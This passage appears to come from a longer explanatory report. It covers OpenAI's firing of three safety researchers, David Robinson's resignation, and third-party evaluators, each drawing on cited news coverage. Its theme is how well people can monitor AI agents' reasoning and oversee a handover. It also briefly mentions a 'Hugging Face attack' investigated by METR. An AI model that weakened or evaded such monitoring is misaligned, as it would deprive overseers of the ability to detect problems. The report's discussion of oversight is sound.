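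Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said a manager had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve that ability.

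OpenAI's research leaders gave a different explanation in a note printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They did not describe the violations, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Either way, OpenAI lost people who knew how to monitor its agents. The three also feared that their former colleagues would be less willing to speak openly, which would make it harder for supervisors to learn about problems.

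David Robinson resigned at about the same time. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he said he had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch. Writing such a report requires collecting many kinds of test results and explaining what they mean together, which is close to what a supervisor would have to do before a handover. Robinson thought the leading AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. According to Mint's *Who is David Robinson?*, he had written before leaving that OpenAI was changing significantly by the day, but that he did not know whether it was changing fast enough.

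Outside evaluators may provide some of the missing capacity. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that both companies had promised in September to let third-party evaluators work inside them, report incidents and track safety practices. These evaluators would see much more than outsiders can learn from published papers, and would have less reason than employees to approve a system. The reported promise did not include the power to stop a handover. On 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that they were finalising contracts with the evaluators and would announce details in the coming weeks.
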